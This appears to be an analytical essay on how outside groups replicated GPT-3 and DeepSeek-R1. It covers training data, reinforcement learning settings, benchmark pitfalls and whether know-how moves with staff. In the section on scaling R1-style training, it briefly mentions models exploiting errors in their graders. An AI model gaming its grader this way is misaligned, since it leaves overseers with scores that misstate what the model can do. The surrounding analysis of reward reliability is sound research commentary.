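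His list of possible causes is more useful than his verdict. Three concern the training text:

- OpenAI and Google used a classifier, a program that scores web pages for quality, to remove poor text. Meta and BigScience did not.
- OPT's text contained many duplicates. Zhang and colleagues had removed documents that were at least 95 percent similar, but they warned that the Pile, one of their main sources, needed more cleaning.
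- BLOOM's text was less varied, with a lot of academic material. General web pages from the Common Crawl archive supplied 38 percent of it, compared with 60 percent of GPT-3's training mix.

Yang also noted that OPT's training dataset was small. It held 180 billion tokens, so training on 300 billion tokens meant going through it 1.7 times on average. GPT-3's dataset held about 500 billion tokens.

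His other causes concern the training run. Meta trained OPT in float16, the narrow number format that BigScience gave up for BLOOM, and made many changes during the run. Google's engineers needed to intervene much less with PaLM. When the loss spiked, they went back about 100 updates and skipped 200 to 500 batches of text. BigScience added a normalization layer to BLOOM to keep training stable.

### Secrets, choices and skill

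These causes have different implications for tacit know-how:

| Proposed cause | Model | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | Both | Partly withheld, partly a choice |
| Duplicates in the text | OPT | Mistaken choice |
| Less varied text | BLOOM | Choice that followed from the project's aims |
| Float16 | OPT | Mistaken choice, but GPT-3 had the same handicap |
| Changes during the run | OPT | Missing skill, with unknown effect on quality |
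| Extra normalization layer | BLOOM | Missing experience |

Data filtering looks like the clearest case of withheld knowledge. Yang wrote that OpenAI had not revealed the details of how it processed its text. That is only partly true, because an appendix to the GPT-3 paper describes the classifier. Brown and colleagues trained it to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia, from raw web pages, and it gave each page a score between 0 and 1. They then kept pages at random by a rule that works out as:

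chance of keeping a page = 1 ÷ (2 − score)⁹

A page that the classifier scored 0.9 had a 42 percent chance of staying in the collection, and one scored 0.5 had less than a 3 percent chance. OpenAI did not release the finished collection or the trained classifier, so outsiders could not reproduce the exact text, but they could have built a similar filter.

BigScience did not do so because it wanted people to choose the sources, and because its leaders objected to filters that prefer certain kinds of writing, since these can remove text by or about minorities. Its own filters removed only text that did not seem to be written by humans for humans, and fluent speakers set the thresholds for each language. If this approach lowered BLOOM's scores, the reason was a difference in values.

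Float16 cannot explain why a copy would be worse than GPT-3, because OpenAI's V100s offered no other 16-bit format, as Yang himself points out.

If a lack of skill hurt OPT, it most likely did so through the changes made during the training run. A more experienced team might have avoided them or chosen better ones. But nobody has trained a second OPT-175B without these changes, so their effect on the finished model is unknown. Yang thought outsiders could probably reproduce GPT-3 if they could try many times, but that each attempt was too expensive.

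### A controlled test on small models

BigScience tested some of its choices one at a time on models with 1.3 billion parameters. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measured the models' average accuracy on 27 English tasks without giving them worked examples. Random guessing would score 33.3 percent.

| Change | Score before | Score after |
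|---|---|---|
| Add the normalization layer | 43.46 | 42.24 |
| Train on 13 languages instead of English only | 41.72 | 38.55 |
| Replace OSCAR, a collection of web text, with the Pile | 41.72 | 42.79 |
| Replace GPT-3's way of marking word positions with ALiBi | 41.71 | 43.70 |

The stabilizing layer lowered the score by 1.22 points. As a share of what the model had achieved beyond guessing, the loss was:

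1.22 ÷ (43.46 − 33.3) ≈ 12 percent

This is the only one of Yang's proposed causes that a controlled experiment has confirmed, at least for small models. BigScience kept the layer anyway because its engineers did not have enough experience to know whether BLOOM would be stable without it after they switched to a better number format. They could not have learned this for certain from any document, since very few people had trained a model that large.

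The same experiments suggest that the layer was not BLOOM's main handicap in English. Training on many languages lowered English performance more than twice as much as the layer did. BLOOM also used ALiBi, which makes the network give less weight to more distant words, and ALiBi raised performance by more than the layer lowered it. If these effects added up, BLOOM's design would be slightly better than GPT-3's, and training on many languages would account for its weaker English, but nobody tested the combination. The BLOOM paper also questions whether results from models with 1.3 billion parameters apply to the full-size model, because other researchers had found that networks begin to behave differently above about 6.7 billion.

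One small mistake in these experiments was clearly a matter of skill. The engineers rejected SwiGLU, an alternative to the GELU function, because it made training slower. They later discovered that most of the slowdown came from giving a layer a width of 5,456, which does not divide evenly among a GPU's processing units. Someone with more GPU experience might have spotted this immediately. The published paper now recommends SwiGLU to others, although it would have raised the score by only 0.16 points.

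BigScience's best small model trained on the Pile still scored 1.8 points lower than OpenAI's Babbage, which scored 45.30 percent and which the researchers believed also had 1.3 billion parameters. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues thought better data was the most likely reason, but they could not check because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. They also could not confirm that the API's Babbage was the model in the GPT-3 paper. A footnote in their paper identifies it as text-babbage-001, which HELM lists separately from the original babbage and groups with OpenAI's instruction-tuned models. If the footnote is right, this comparison has the same flaw as those between OPT and text-davinci-002.

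### Cottier's second thoughts

Cottier's study classified OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3. Soon after he published it, readers told him that people who worked with the model considered it much worse than GPT-3, regardless of its benchmark results. He replied that he would probably not classify it that way if he were starting again. He explained that he had held on to a nearly finished report for months and had missed some evidence that should have changed his mind.

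One of these readers acknowledged that GPT-3 in 2022 was very different from GPT-3 in 2020. Cottier thought this mattered little for his comparison, because Meta had used the scores from the original paper. That is a good defense of the benchmark figures, but he changed his mind because of users' impressions, which may well have come from the newer models. Given OPT's position in HELM, his original classification seems at least as reasonable as the revised one.

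If OPT does not count as a replication, the 23 months are only the time Meta took to publish an unsuccessful copy, and nobody had replicated GPT-3 by the end of 2022, 31 months after OpenAI's paper. Those 31 months don't measure how hard the task was, since hardly anyone had tried.

### LLaMA and the lag under each definition

Meta itself soon produced a much better model than OPT. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of models that it had trained entirely on publicly available text. It reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 was 13 times larger. Meta trained this version on a trillion tokens, which by the usual rule took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute:

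6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 7.8 × 10²² FLOP

DeepMind's published Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.02 for LLaMA-13B and 2.00 for GPT-3, so the longer training run was enough to bring the smaller model almost level. Something else, such as cleaner text or a better design, must have put it ahead. LLaMA's developers removed duplicates and filtered web pages without needing OpenAI's secret collection. Their filter was a simple classifier trained to recognize the kind of page that Wikipedia cites.

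LLaMA was an emulation, since Meta did not copy GPT-3's size or all of its design. Whether it ends the wait for a successful match depends on what counts as success:

| Definition of success | First model to meet it | Months after GPT-3's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Any model at least as good, counted from the end of training | Gopher | 7 |
| The same, counted from publication | HyperCLOVA, if its scores in Korean count; otherwise Jurassic-1-Jumbo | 12 or 14 |
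| Same design, with average scores within 2 percent in Meta's tests | OPT-175B | 23 |
| Same design, and as good in the opinion of users | None by the end of 2022 | – |
| Open-weight model that clearly does better | LLaMA-13B | 33 |

GLM-130B, released 26 months after GPT-3, might qualify for the last row because Cottier judged it probably better than GPT-3. But it ranked below OPT for accuracy on HELM, so LLaMA is the first clear case.

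The 33-month figure is the weakest evidence about skill, because it includes the wait for a company that could build such a model to release one to outsiders. The seven-month figure for Gopher is still the better guide, and it does not depend on whether OPT-175B was a good copy.

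## Attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1 from its published method

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (RLHF Book, *Lecture 5*). According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company published the parameters of R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, along with code for running them. It did not release the training problems or the training code. A week later, Hugging Face's *Open-R1* announced a project to rebuild the missing parts, and noted that outsiders did not know how DeepSeek had chosen its data or which settings worked best. The attempts that followed come close to an experiment testing how much of the knowledge needed to train a model is missing from the published paper.

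DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model, and reached 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, which gave outsiders a score to match. Anyone could download Qwen2.5-32B, so differences in pretraining could not affect the comparison. By May 2025, enough groups had tried for *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) to survey their attempts.

### Open-R1

Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) set out three steps: train small models on R1's answers, repeat R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and train a base model through all of R1's stages. The team marked the first step complete on 26 May 2025. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than DeepSeek's equivalent on AIME 2024 (52.7 percent against 51.3) but lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems (89.0 percent against 93.5). This model learned from R1's answers, so its scores do not show whether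 outsiders could repeat the reinforcement learning.

Even copying required some engineering that the R1 paper did not cover. R1's answers averaged about 6,000 tokens. Hugging Face found that 16 GPUs could handle only 8 requests at a time before their memory filled up, while 32 GPUs could handle 32. A change of software then raised the output from 15 to 25 solutions per GPU per hour, as Hugging Face reported in a later update. With 512 GPUs, that gives:

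25 × 24 × 512 ≈ 307,000 solutions a day

The engineers worked this out by trial and error, and the first working setup took them about a week.

The paper also left out a detail about testing. DeepSeek had drawn between 4 and 64 answers to each problem and averaged the results, but did not specify the number for each test. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the number matters. The random error in a score of p is at most:

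√(p × (1 − p) ÷ (30 × answers per problem))

The standard error of a 70 percent score is 4.2 percentage points with 4 answers per problem and 1.0 with 64. Hugging Face measured 63.0 percent for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while DeepSeek had reported 70.0. The gap could easily be chance if DeepSeek used 4 answers per problem, but if it used 64, something else probably differed between the two tests.

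Open-R1's second step went more slowly. *Training R1-Zero-like models with Open R1* (2025), Hugging Face's logbook of reinforcement learning experiments, records that in April the engineers were surprised to find training more stable without DeepSeek's KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference copy. Making more updates from each batch of answers sped up learning but made it less stable. The second and third steps were still unfinished at the end of May, although Hugging Face had experienced engineers and plenty of GPUs. It had also spent much of its effort on datasets, so the delay may be due as much to its priorities as to the difficulty of the work.

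### TinyZero

The most publicized reproduction was also the smallest. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on multiplication and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They report in *TinyZero* that the model learned to check its work and search for solutions, and that anyone could repeat this for less than $30.

The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* described an experiment led by Jiayi Pan as a replication of R1. Pan had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". The experiment is good evidence that the basic algorithm was easy to get working, but no evidence that a small team could reach R1's level in mathematics, because Countdown needs only arithmetic and a search through a limited number of combinations.

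### Two groups that reached DeepSeek's score

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University trained Qwen2.5-32B with the PPO algorithm instead of DeepSeek's GRPO. They left out the KL penalty and rewarded only correct answers. They collected about 129,000 problems, but for the last 100 updates they trained only on about 13,000 hard ones, which the model had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts.

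The result was 48.1 percent on AIME 2024. With 16 answers per problem, the random error could be as large as 2.3 points, so the model was level with DeepSeek's rather than better. Hu and colleagues also say that they needed only a tenth as many training steps. But each of their steps used 128 problems with 64 answers each, or 8,192 answers, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. If DeepSeek used the same batch size for its Qwen run, Open-Reasoner-Zero needed more answers in total:

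8,192 ÷ 512 ÷ 10 ≈ 1.6 times as many

The other group, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, first tried an ordinary version of GRPO on the same base model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DAPO* that this run reached only 30 percent, 17 points below DeepSeek's result. They then made four changes to the algorithm and reached 50 percent. They used a much smaller set of about 17,000 problems, which they had rewritten so that every answer was a whole number that software could check reliably. According to the project page, ByteDance Seed's *DAPO*, training used 128 Nvidia H20 GPUs.

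| Project | Starting model | Training data | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own run | Qwen2.5-32B | Not published | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 problems | 48.1 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems | 50 |
| Open-R1, first step | A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model | 350,000 of R1's answers | 52.7 |
| TinyZero | A 3-billion-parameter base model | Countdown and multiplication | – |

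Yu and colleagues' paper, dated 17 March 2025, cites Open-Reasoner-Zero, so two outside groups had matched DeepSeek's run within eight weeks of R1's release.

### DAPO's four changes

Yu and colleagues added the changes one after another. Their treatment of long answers takes up two rows of the table:

| Version | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 | – |
| Ignore answers that were cut off | 36 | 6 |
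| Raise the upper clip limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalize long answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Replace problems that teach nothing | 50 | 8 |

**Long answers.** The software cuts off any answer that reaches a maximum length, and by default it treats that answer as wrong. A model can therefore lose points for sound reasoning that was merely slow. The team first left such answers out of the updates. It then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its full value of 1 at 20,480:

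penalty = (length − 16,384) ÷ 4,096

A correct answer earns 1 point, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens would earn 0.5.

**The clip limit.** With GRPO's usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the algorithm stops encouraging it, while a token at 0.9 can rise almost to certainty. Unusual steps in an argument gain ground slowly, and the model soon writes nearly identical answers to the same problem. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one alone. If a rare token rose by the full amount in ten successive rounds, the difference would be considerable:

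0.01 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

0.01 × 1.28¹⁰ ≈ 0.12

Ordinary GRPO gives each answer the same total weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, the model learns little from good long reasoning and is barely penalized for long stretches of gibberish. The team gave every token the same weight instead. This gained only a point, but they valued it because it made training more stable.

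In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem that it solves in all 16 attempts or in none. As the model improved, it solved more problems in all 16 attempts, so fewer problems in each batch were useful. The team's software therefore kept drawing new problems until it had a full batch that the model had solved in some attempts but not all.

The total gain is better established than the contribution of each change. With 32 answers per problem, the random error in each score could be as large as 1.6 points, and training the same version twice might give different results. Two of the DAPO researchers later repeated parts of the experiment for verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the free software they had used. They scored 44 percent without the last two changes, 50 after giving tokens equal weight, and 52 after also replacing problems. These gains of 6 and 2 points are almost the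 reverse of the original result. The first run used different chips and older software, which may explain some of the difference. According to the documentation, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, did not ignore cut-off answers, even though the paper credits that step with 6 points.

### Omitted detail or missing skill

Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had left critical details out of the R1 paper, since other groups had run into similar problems. DeepSeek's expanded paper of September 2025 gives this some support. It reports a clip limit of 10, far looser than the usual 0.2 or DAPO's 0.28, and a team that knew this number in January might have avoided the early loss of variety. The original paper also left out the problems DeepSeek trained on. Hu and colleagues found that their own results kept improving as they added more problems, so some of the 17-point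 gap may have come from the data rather than the algorithm.

However, Open-Reasoner-Zero kept the usual limit of 0.2 and reached about the same score with a different algorithm. The two groups seem to have found separate ways of making the training work. This looks more like general competence at running such experiments than like both groups finding one withheld trick on which DeepSeek's result depended.

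Each of DAPO's remedies takes only a few lines of code, but knowing which ones the run needed was harder. The team diagnosed problems by watching the length of the answers, the reward and the variety of the model's output. They write that well-reasoned changes frequently had unexpected results, and that small differences in data or settings could grow into large ones. The verl documentation advises users to change only one thing at a time. It also warns that an optional setting for faster generation may make the model worse, for reasons its developers had not yet found. Meta's engineers needed similar judgment for OPT-175B.

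The ByteDance and StepFun groups did need tacit know-how, but acquiring it did not delay them for long. Learning took up only part of the eight weeks, which also included collecting problems, adapting software and training the models. Both companies were already training large language models, and a less experienced company might have needed longer. Once the ByteDance group published its code and data, such a company could start from a working system.

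### Starting models that could already reason

Some reproductions looked more successful than they were because the starting model already had the ability that training was supposed to create. Small projects treated it as a sign of success when their models stopped to correct themselves, as R1-Zero did. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting point, on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but answers with these remarks were not necessarily more accurate. A model that starts to show this behavior during a $30 experiment may therefore have learned very little.

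A more serious doubt is whether a higher score shows that a reproduction worked. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba mathematics model, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A team training this model with a serious bug in its grading software could therefore have obtained nearly three-quarters of the expected improvement and concluded that its reproduction worked. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with the same kind of rewards.

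Researchers disagree about the cause. The Qwen model's training data may have included the test problems. When researchers gave it the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it filled in the rest of 54.6 percent of them, while Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8 percent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore used newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. On these, correct rewards produced steady progress, random rewards made training erratic, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

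*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards act mainly by changing how varied the model's answers are, rather than through memorization. The researchers used training problems that they believe Alibaba had not used. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave OLMo 2 meaningless strings of tokens as questions and rewarded it by coin toss. The outcome depended sharply on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers concluded that a prompt can bring out useful behavior the model already has, and that random updates sometimes strengthen that behavior.

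These findings weaken claims that rest on a small Qwen model and an old test. They weaken the comparison between DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepSeek's run less, because all three started from the same model and any memorized problems would have helped them equally. The absolute scores are more doubtful. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.1 percent on AIME 2024 but only 36.0 percent on AIME 2025, which was held after Alibaba had released the base model. The newer problems may have been harder, but the older score probably overstates the model's ability somewhat.

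### From small models to a trillion parameters

Other groups soon released complete systems. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) came with training code, data and finished models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. More recently, the MiniCPM RL Team released training code and a checkpoint for a 2-billion-parameter model that solves 81 percent of AIME 2025, compared with 75 percent for R1 and 1 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained in early 2025. But Hu and colleagues started from a plain base model, while the MiniCPM team started from one that had already been fine-tuned. The team's improvements to reinforcement learning account for only the difference between 74 and 81 percent, so a small model's high score mostly reflects how good its starting point was.

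Large experiments are rarer because they cost so much. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied R1-Zero's approach to a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of which are used in each prediction. The researchers, from Renmin University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, used 320 Nvidia H200 GPUs. After its first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 89.1 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9 percent for R1-Zero. A 104-billion-parameter model in the same project reached only 71.7 percent, even though it trained for 5,200 steps and the larger model for 3,600.

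Tang and colleagues say that training at this size needed only a few simple changes, but some of them contradict what smaller projects had found. The KL penalty is the clearest case:

| Project | Model size | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 7 billion | Better results without it |
| Open-R1 | 7 billion | More stable without it |
| DAPO | 32 billion | Removed as unnecessary |
| Ring-Zero | 104 billion | Training collapsed without it |
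| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 671 billion | Kept, with a small weight |

These projects differ in more than size. Tang and colleagues used an algorithm that encourages unlikely tokens more strongly, which speeds up learning but makes it less stable. They also dropped the penalty in a later stage, after fine-tuning had steadied the model. Even so, an engineer who had read only the three smaller studies would have removed the penalty on good evidence and could have ruined a very expensive run.

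A second problem took a long time to appear. Laboratories usually generate answers with one program and calculate the updates with another. Because the two programs round numbers differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the ratio in the training formula magnifies the difference. In tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, training without a correction collapsed within about 800 steps. A published remedy postponed the collapse until about step 2,700. Tang and colleagues avoided it by using the update program's probabilities in the numerator of the ratio and doing the most sensitive calculations in 32 bits. A short reproduction could have finished successfully before either collapse began.

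A grader that seems reliable with a small model may also fail with a larger one. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can exploit an error in its grader only if it is capable enough to produce the answer that triggers it. But larger models are sometimes easier to train. The 104-billion-parameter model needed a specially designed reward to get it to organize its reasoning and check its results, while the trillion-parameter model began to do both without one.

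Even Tang and colleagues lacked the resources to compare their design choices at full size, so they compared them on the smaller model. Anyone planning a frontier run must likewise judge which small-scale results will hold at full size. The 2025 reproductions did not require that judgment. They also began with models that other companies had pretrained, and mostly used mathematics problems with short answers that software could check. They are strong evidence that outsiders with a good base model could quickly learn to do R1's reinforcement learning, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those outsiders could have built such a base model themselves.

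## Whether know-how moves with people

The groups that reproduced R1's reinforcement learning worked mostly from papers and code. Tacit know-how should instead spread when people who have trained frontier models change jobs and take their skill with them. New companies should therefore catch up quickly if they have such people and struggle if they don't.

### Companies that frontier researchers founded

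Anthropic is the earliest case. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that at least nine other OpenAI employees joined him and his sister Daniela. Both Amodeis had worked on GPT-3, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021).

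An outside commenter on Cottier's study guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally after about six months. The first published evidence is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., December 2021), which described a model with 52 billion parameters. Eight of its 22 authors had also co-written the GPT-3 paper, and they did much of the work that requires experience. Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's first author, led the engineering of the training system, and Sam McCandlish led pretraining.

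Anthropic trained the model on 400 billion tokens, in much the same way as GPT-3:

6 × 52 billion × 400 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Anthropic's model used about 40 percent of GPT-3's compute, but DeepMind's Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.01 for it, almost the same as GPT-3's 2.00. Test results also suggest that the two models are close. Anthropic's model ranked third of 30 for accuracy in Liang and colleagues' comparison, well above the original GPT-3, but it had the advantage of tuning with human feedback. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it scored 69.6 percent and OPT-175B scored 30.9 when the prompt listed the possible answers together. When the models judged each answer separately, with a correction for how likely its wording was in general, Anthropic's model scored 55.8 and OPT-175B scored 58.6. The second method probably rewards tuning less, and it puts Anthropic's model close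 to OPT-175B and therefore to GPT-3.

Anthropic thus reached GPT-3's level within a year of its founding, and probably some months before the paper came out, since the paper reports many experiments on the finished model. AI21 Labs, which had no comparable group of OpenAI veterans, took about a year after the GPT-3 paper to reach that level. But AI21 was already an established company, while Anthropic had to hire staff and build its training system from scratch.

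The French company Mistral AI was faster still, but had an easier target. Two of its three founders had helped build Meta's LLaMA, and the third had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind. Five months after starting the company in April 2023, they released a small model that outperformed a Meta model nearly twice its size. In December they released Mixtral. Mistral reported that it was as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's year-old successor to GPT-3, on most standard tests.

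Thinking Machines has the most money of the three, but its speed is the least impressive. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and had raised $2 billion by July, according to *Thinking Machines Lab* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The company released its first model, Inkling, a year later, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

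| Company | Early funding | First competitive model | Time from founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $124 million | 52-billion-parameter model, December 2021 | under 12 months |
| Mistral AI | €105 million | Mixtral, December 2023 | about 8 months |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion | Inkling, July 2026 | about 17 months |

"Competitive" means something different in each row, since none of the three models was the best of its time. Thinking Machines acknowledges this about Inkling and calls it the company's first major training effort. Its published comparison includes these scores, in percent:

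| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 97.1 | 95.8 | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions (text only) | 29.7 | 29.4 | 35.9 | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro, software engineering | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.4 | 62.1 | 80.0 |

Inkling was slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and well behind the best Chinese and American models. Inkling has 975 billion parameters, of which it uses 41 billion for each prediction, and its pretraining used more than three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's. Its mixture-of-experts layers largely follow V3's published design, so veterans of OpenAI were learning from a Chinese company's paper. This is the reverse of what we would expect if know-how simply moved with people.

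The team also seems to have learned a lot from its first run. Alongside Inkling it previewed Inkling-Small, which uses only 12 billion parameters in each prediction but scored 53.2 percent on SWE-bench Pro, about a point less than the larger model. Thinking Machines attributes this result to better data and a better pretraining recipe. Those improvements did not make up for the smaller size in factual recall, where Inkling-Small scored 20.9 percent on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 43.9 percent for Inkling.

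The main difficulty with all three cases is that people, money and reputation arrive together. Anthropic (2021) mentioned its team's research on GPT-3 when it announced its $124 million, and Murati's company raised its $2 billion a year before it had a model to show. Investors were paying for the founders' records. The money bought chips, and the founders' names attracted other good engineers. The founders also knew things that their former employers had kept secret. A company with plenty of money but no such veterans would be a better test, and DeepSeek comes close.

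### DeepSeek's new graduates

According to The Korea Times (2025), DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that most of the company's core technical staff were new graduates or had one or two years' experience. A headhunter told the Chinese outlet 36Kr, in an article translated by KrASIA, that DeepSeek often rejected candidates with more than eight years' experience. Many recruits had never trained a model, and some had not studied computer science.

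Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. Of the 201 authors whose affiliations they could find, 111 had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for only one year. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers. In that update, 145 of 271 authors had only Chinese affiliations and 80 had an American one.

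Very few of these connections were to laboratories that train frontier models. Zegart and Johnston's list of American institutions includes Google once and doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic. The Google entry is a current affiliation, so that person may have left DeepSeek for Google.

The true number of researchers with foreign experience may be lower. The career data come from OpenAlex, an automated catalog of research publications that can mix up people who have the same name. The American employers on the list include a children's hospital, several drug companies and a maker of fuel cells. In the data, Liang appears to have moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although both his degrees are from Zhejiang University. College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?* checked R1's 18 core contributors by hand and found information about the education of 12. All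 12 had studied in mainland China or Hong Kong, including one researcher whose career started in the United States according to Zegart and Johnston.

DeepSeek's closest link to a leading foreign company is through Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing. Daya Guo, one of R1's core contributors, earned his doctorate in a joint program with the lab, and another DeepSeek researcher had interned there. This was good preparation for research, but it would not have taught them how to keep a frontier-scale training run going.

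Zegart and Johnston dispute that DeepSeek's staff were inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's o1, but had published cited work slightly more consistently. However, citations measure academic research, and someone can have hundreds of them without ever having fixed a diverging training run.

DeepSeek's success is strong evidence that a company does not need to hire people who have already built a frontier model. It is weaker evidence that the work needs no tacit know-how, because DeepSeek had time to develop its own. KrASIA reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had assembled nearly 100 AI engineers before DeepSeek's launch in May 2023. Zegart and Johnston found 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers. The four core contributors to a coding model in June 2024 were also core contributors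 to R1. Developers could use almost as much compute as they wanted once Liang considered their idea promising, so they got plenty of practice. Cottier's minimum for a core team, two years of combined experience with large models, is also low, since eight beginners working together accumulate that much in three months.

DeepSeek took about 19 months from its founding to release V3, only slightly longer than Thinking Machines took to release Inkling. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek inherited engineers and chips from High-Flyer, while Thinking Machines was also developing other products. Still, Thinking Machines was not much faster, even though it had experienced founders and could start from V3's published design.

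Several other Chinese companies took the opposite approach to hiring. KrASIA reports that StepFun's founder recruited former colleagues from Microsoft Research Asia, and that 01.AI's founding team came from companies including Microsoft, Google and ByteDance. StepFun's researchers were nonetheless among those who reproduced part of R1's training after DeepSeek published it. If experience at a leading laboratory were decisive, these companies should have been ahead of DeepSeek. Moonshot AI better fits the usual expectation that know-how moves with people. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, and it released its own reasoning model in the same month as R1.

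### Meta's expensive rebuild

Meta fell behind despite having money, chips and years of experience. Its engineers had trained OPT-175B and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not impress developers. Abdullahi (2026), in *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark' AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*, also mentions accusations that the company had gamed benchmarks. Fortune (2026) reports that a former Meta AI executive denied that the company had trained on test questions.

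*Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests that this failure came from how Meta's teams worked together. A lack of compute cannot explain it, and a lack of individual skill is not a convincing explanation either. A finished model has to combine the work of many people, and a company can do a lot of good research without "being able to put it together". This becomes more likely when senior managers impose technical decisions that experiments don't support, or when teams insist on including their own contribution. According to the newsletter, leading laboratories keep their team structures secret. The ability to run such an organization may be tacit know-how that belongs to a group, in which case hiring a few of its members would transfer only part of it.

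Interconnects estimates that the team behind Tülu 3, a set of openly documented post-training methods, would have finished about a month sooner if it had been doing the same kind of work all year. The project ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024, so restarting took up roughly a quarter of that time, even for people who had built the previous versions.

Meta responded by recruiting experienced people. In June 2025 it announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, whose data company, Scale AI, had just sold Meta a stake for $14.3 billion. Meta offered some engineers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to ARY News' *Muse Spark* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) reports that the unit spent nine months building its first model from scratch and released it in April 2026.

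Muse Spark was a clear improvement on its predecessor, Llama 4 Maverick. Noqta's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark, Its First AI Model From Superintelligence Labs* (2026) reports that it needed about a tenth of the compute. But version 1.1, released in July, still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a coding leaderboard that Fortune cited.

The recovery is what one would expect if know-how travels with people, but Meta changed almost everything else at the same time. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, writes that the company spent billions of dollars staffing and equipping the unit. The unit also had new leaders and a new model design. Unlike Maverick, Muse Spark is a reasoning model, and Epoch AI considers reasoning a much larger boost to efficiency than most other innovations. Some of the tenfold saving may therefore come from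 methods that DeepSeek published in January 2025. Meta's old team might have achieved part of the improvement with another year and the same budget.

### What high pay buys

Employers clearly value experienced people. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American companies pay about twice as much even after adjustment for living costs.

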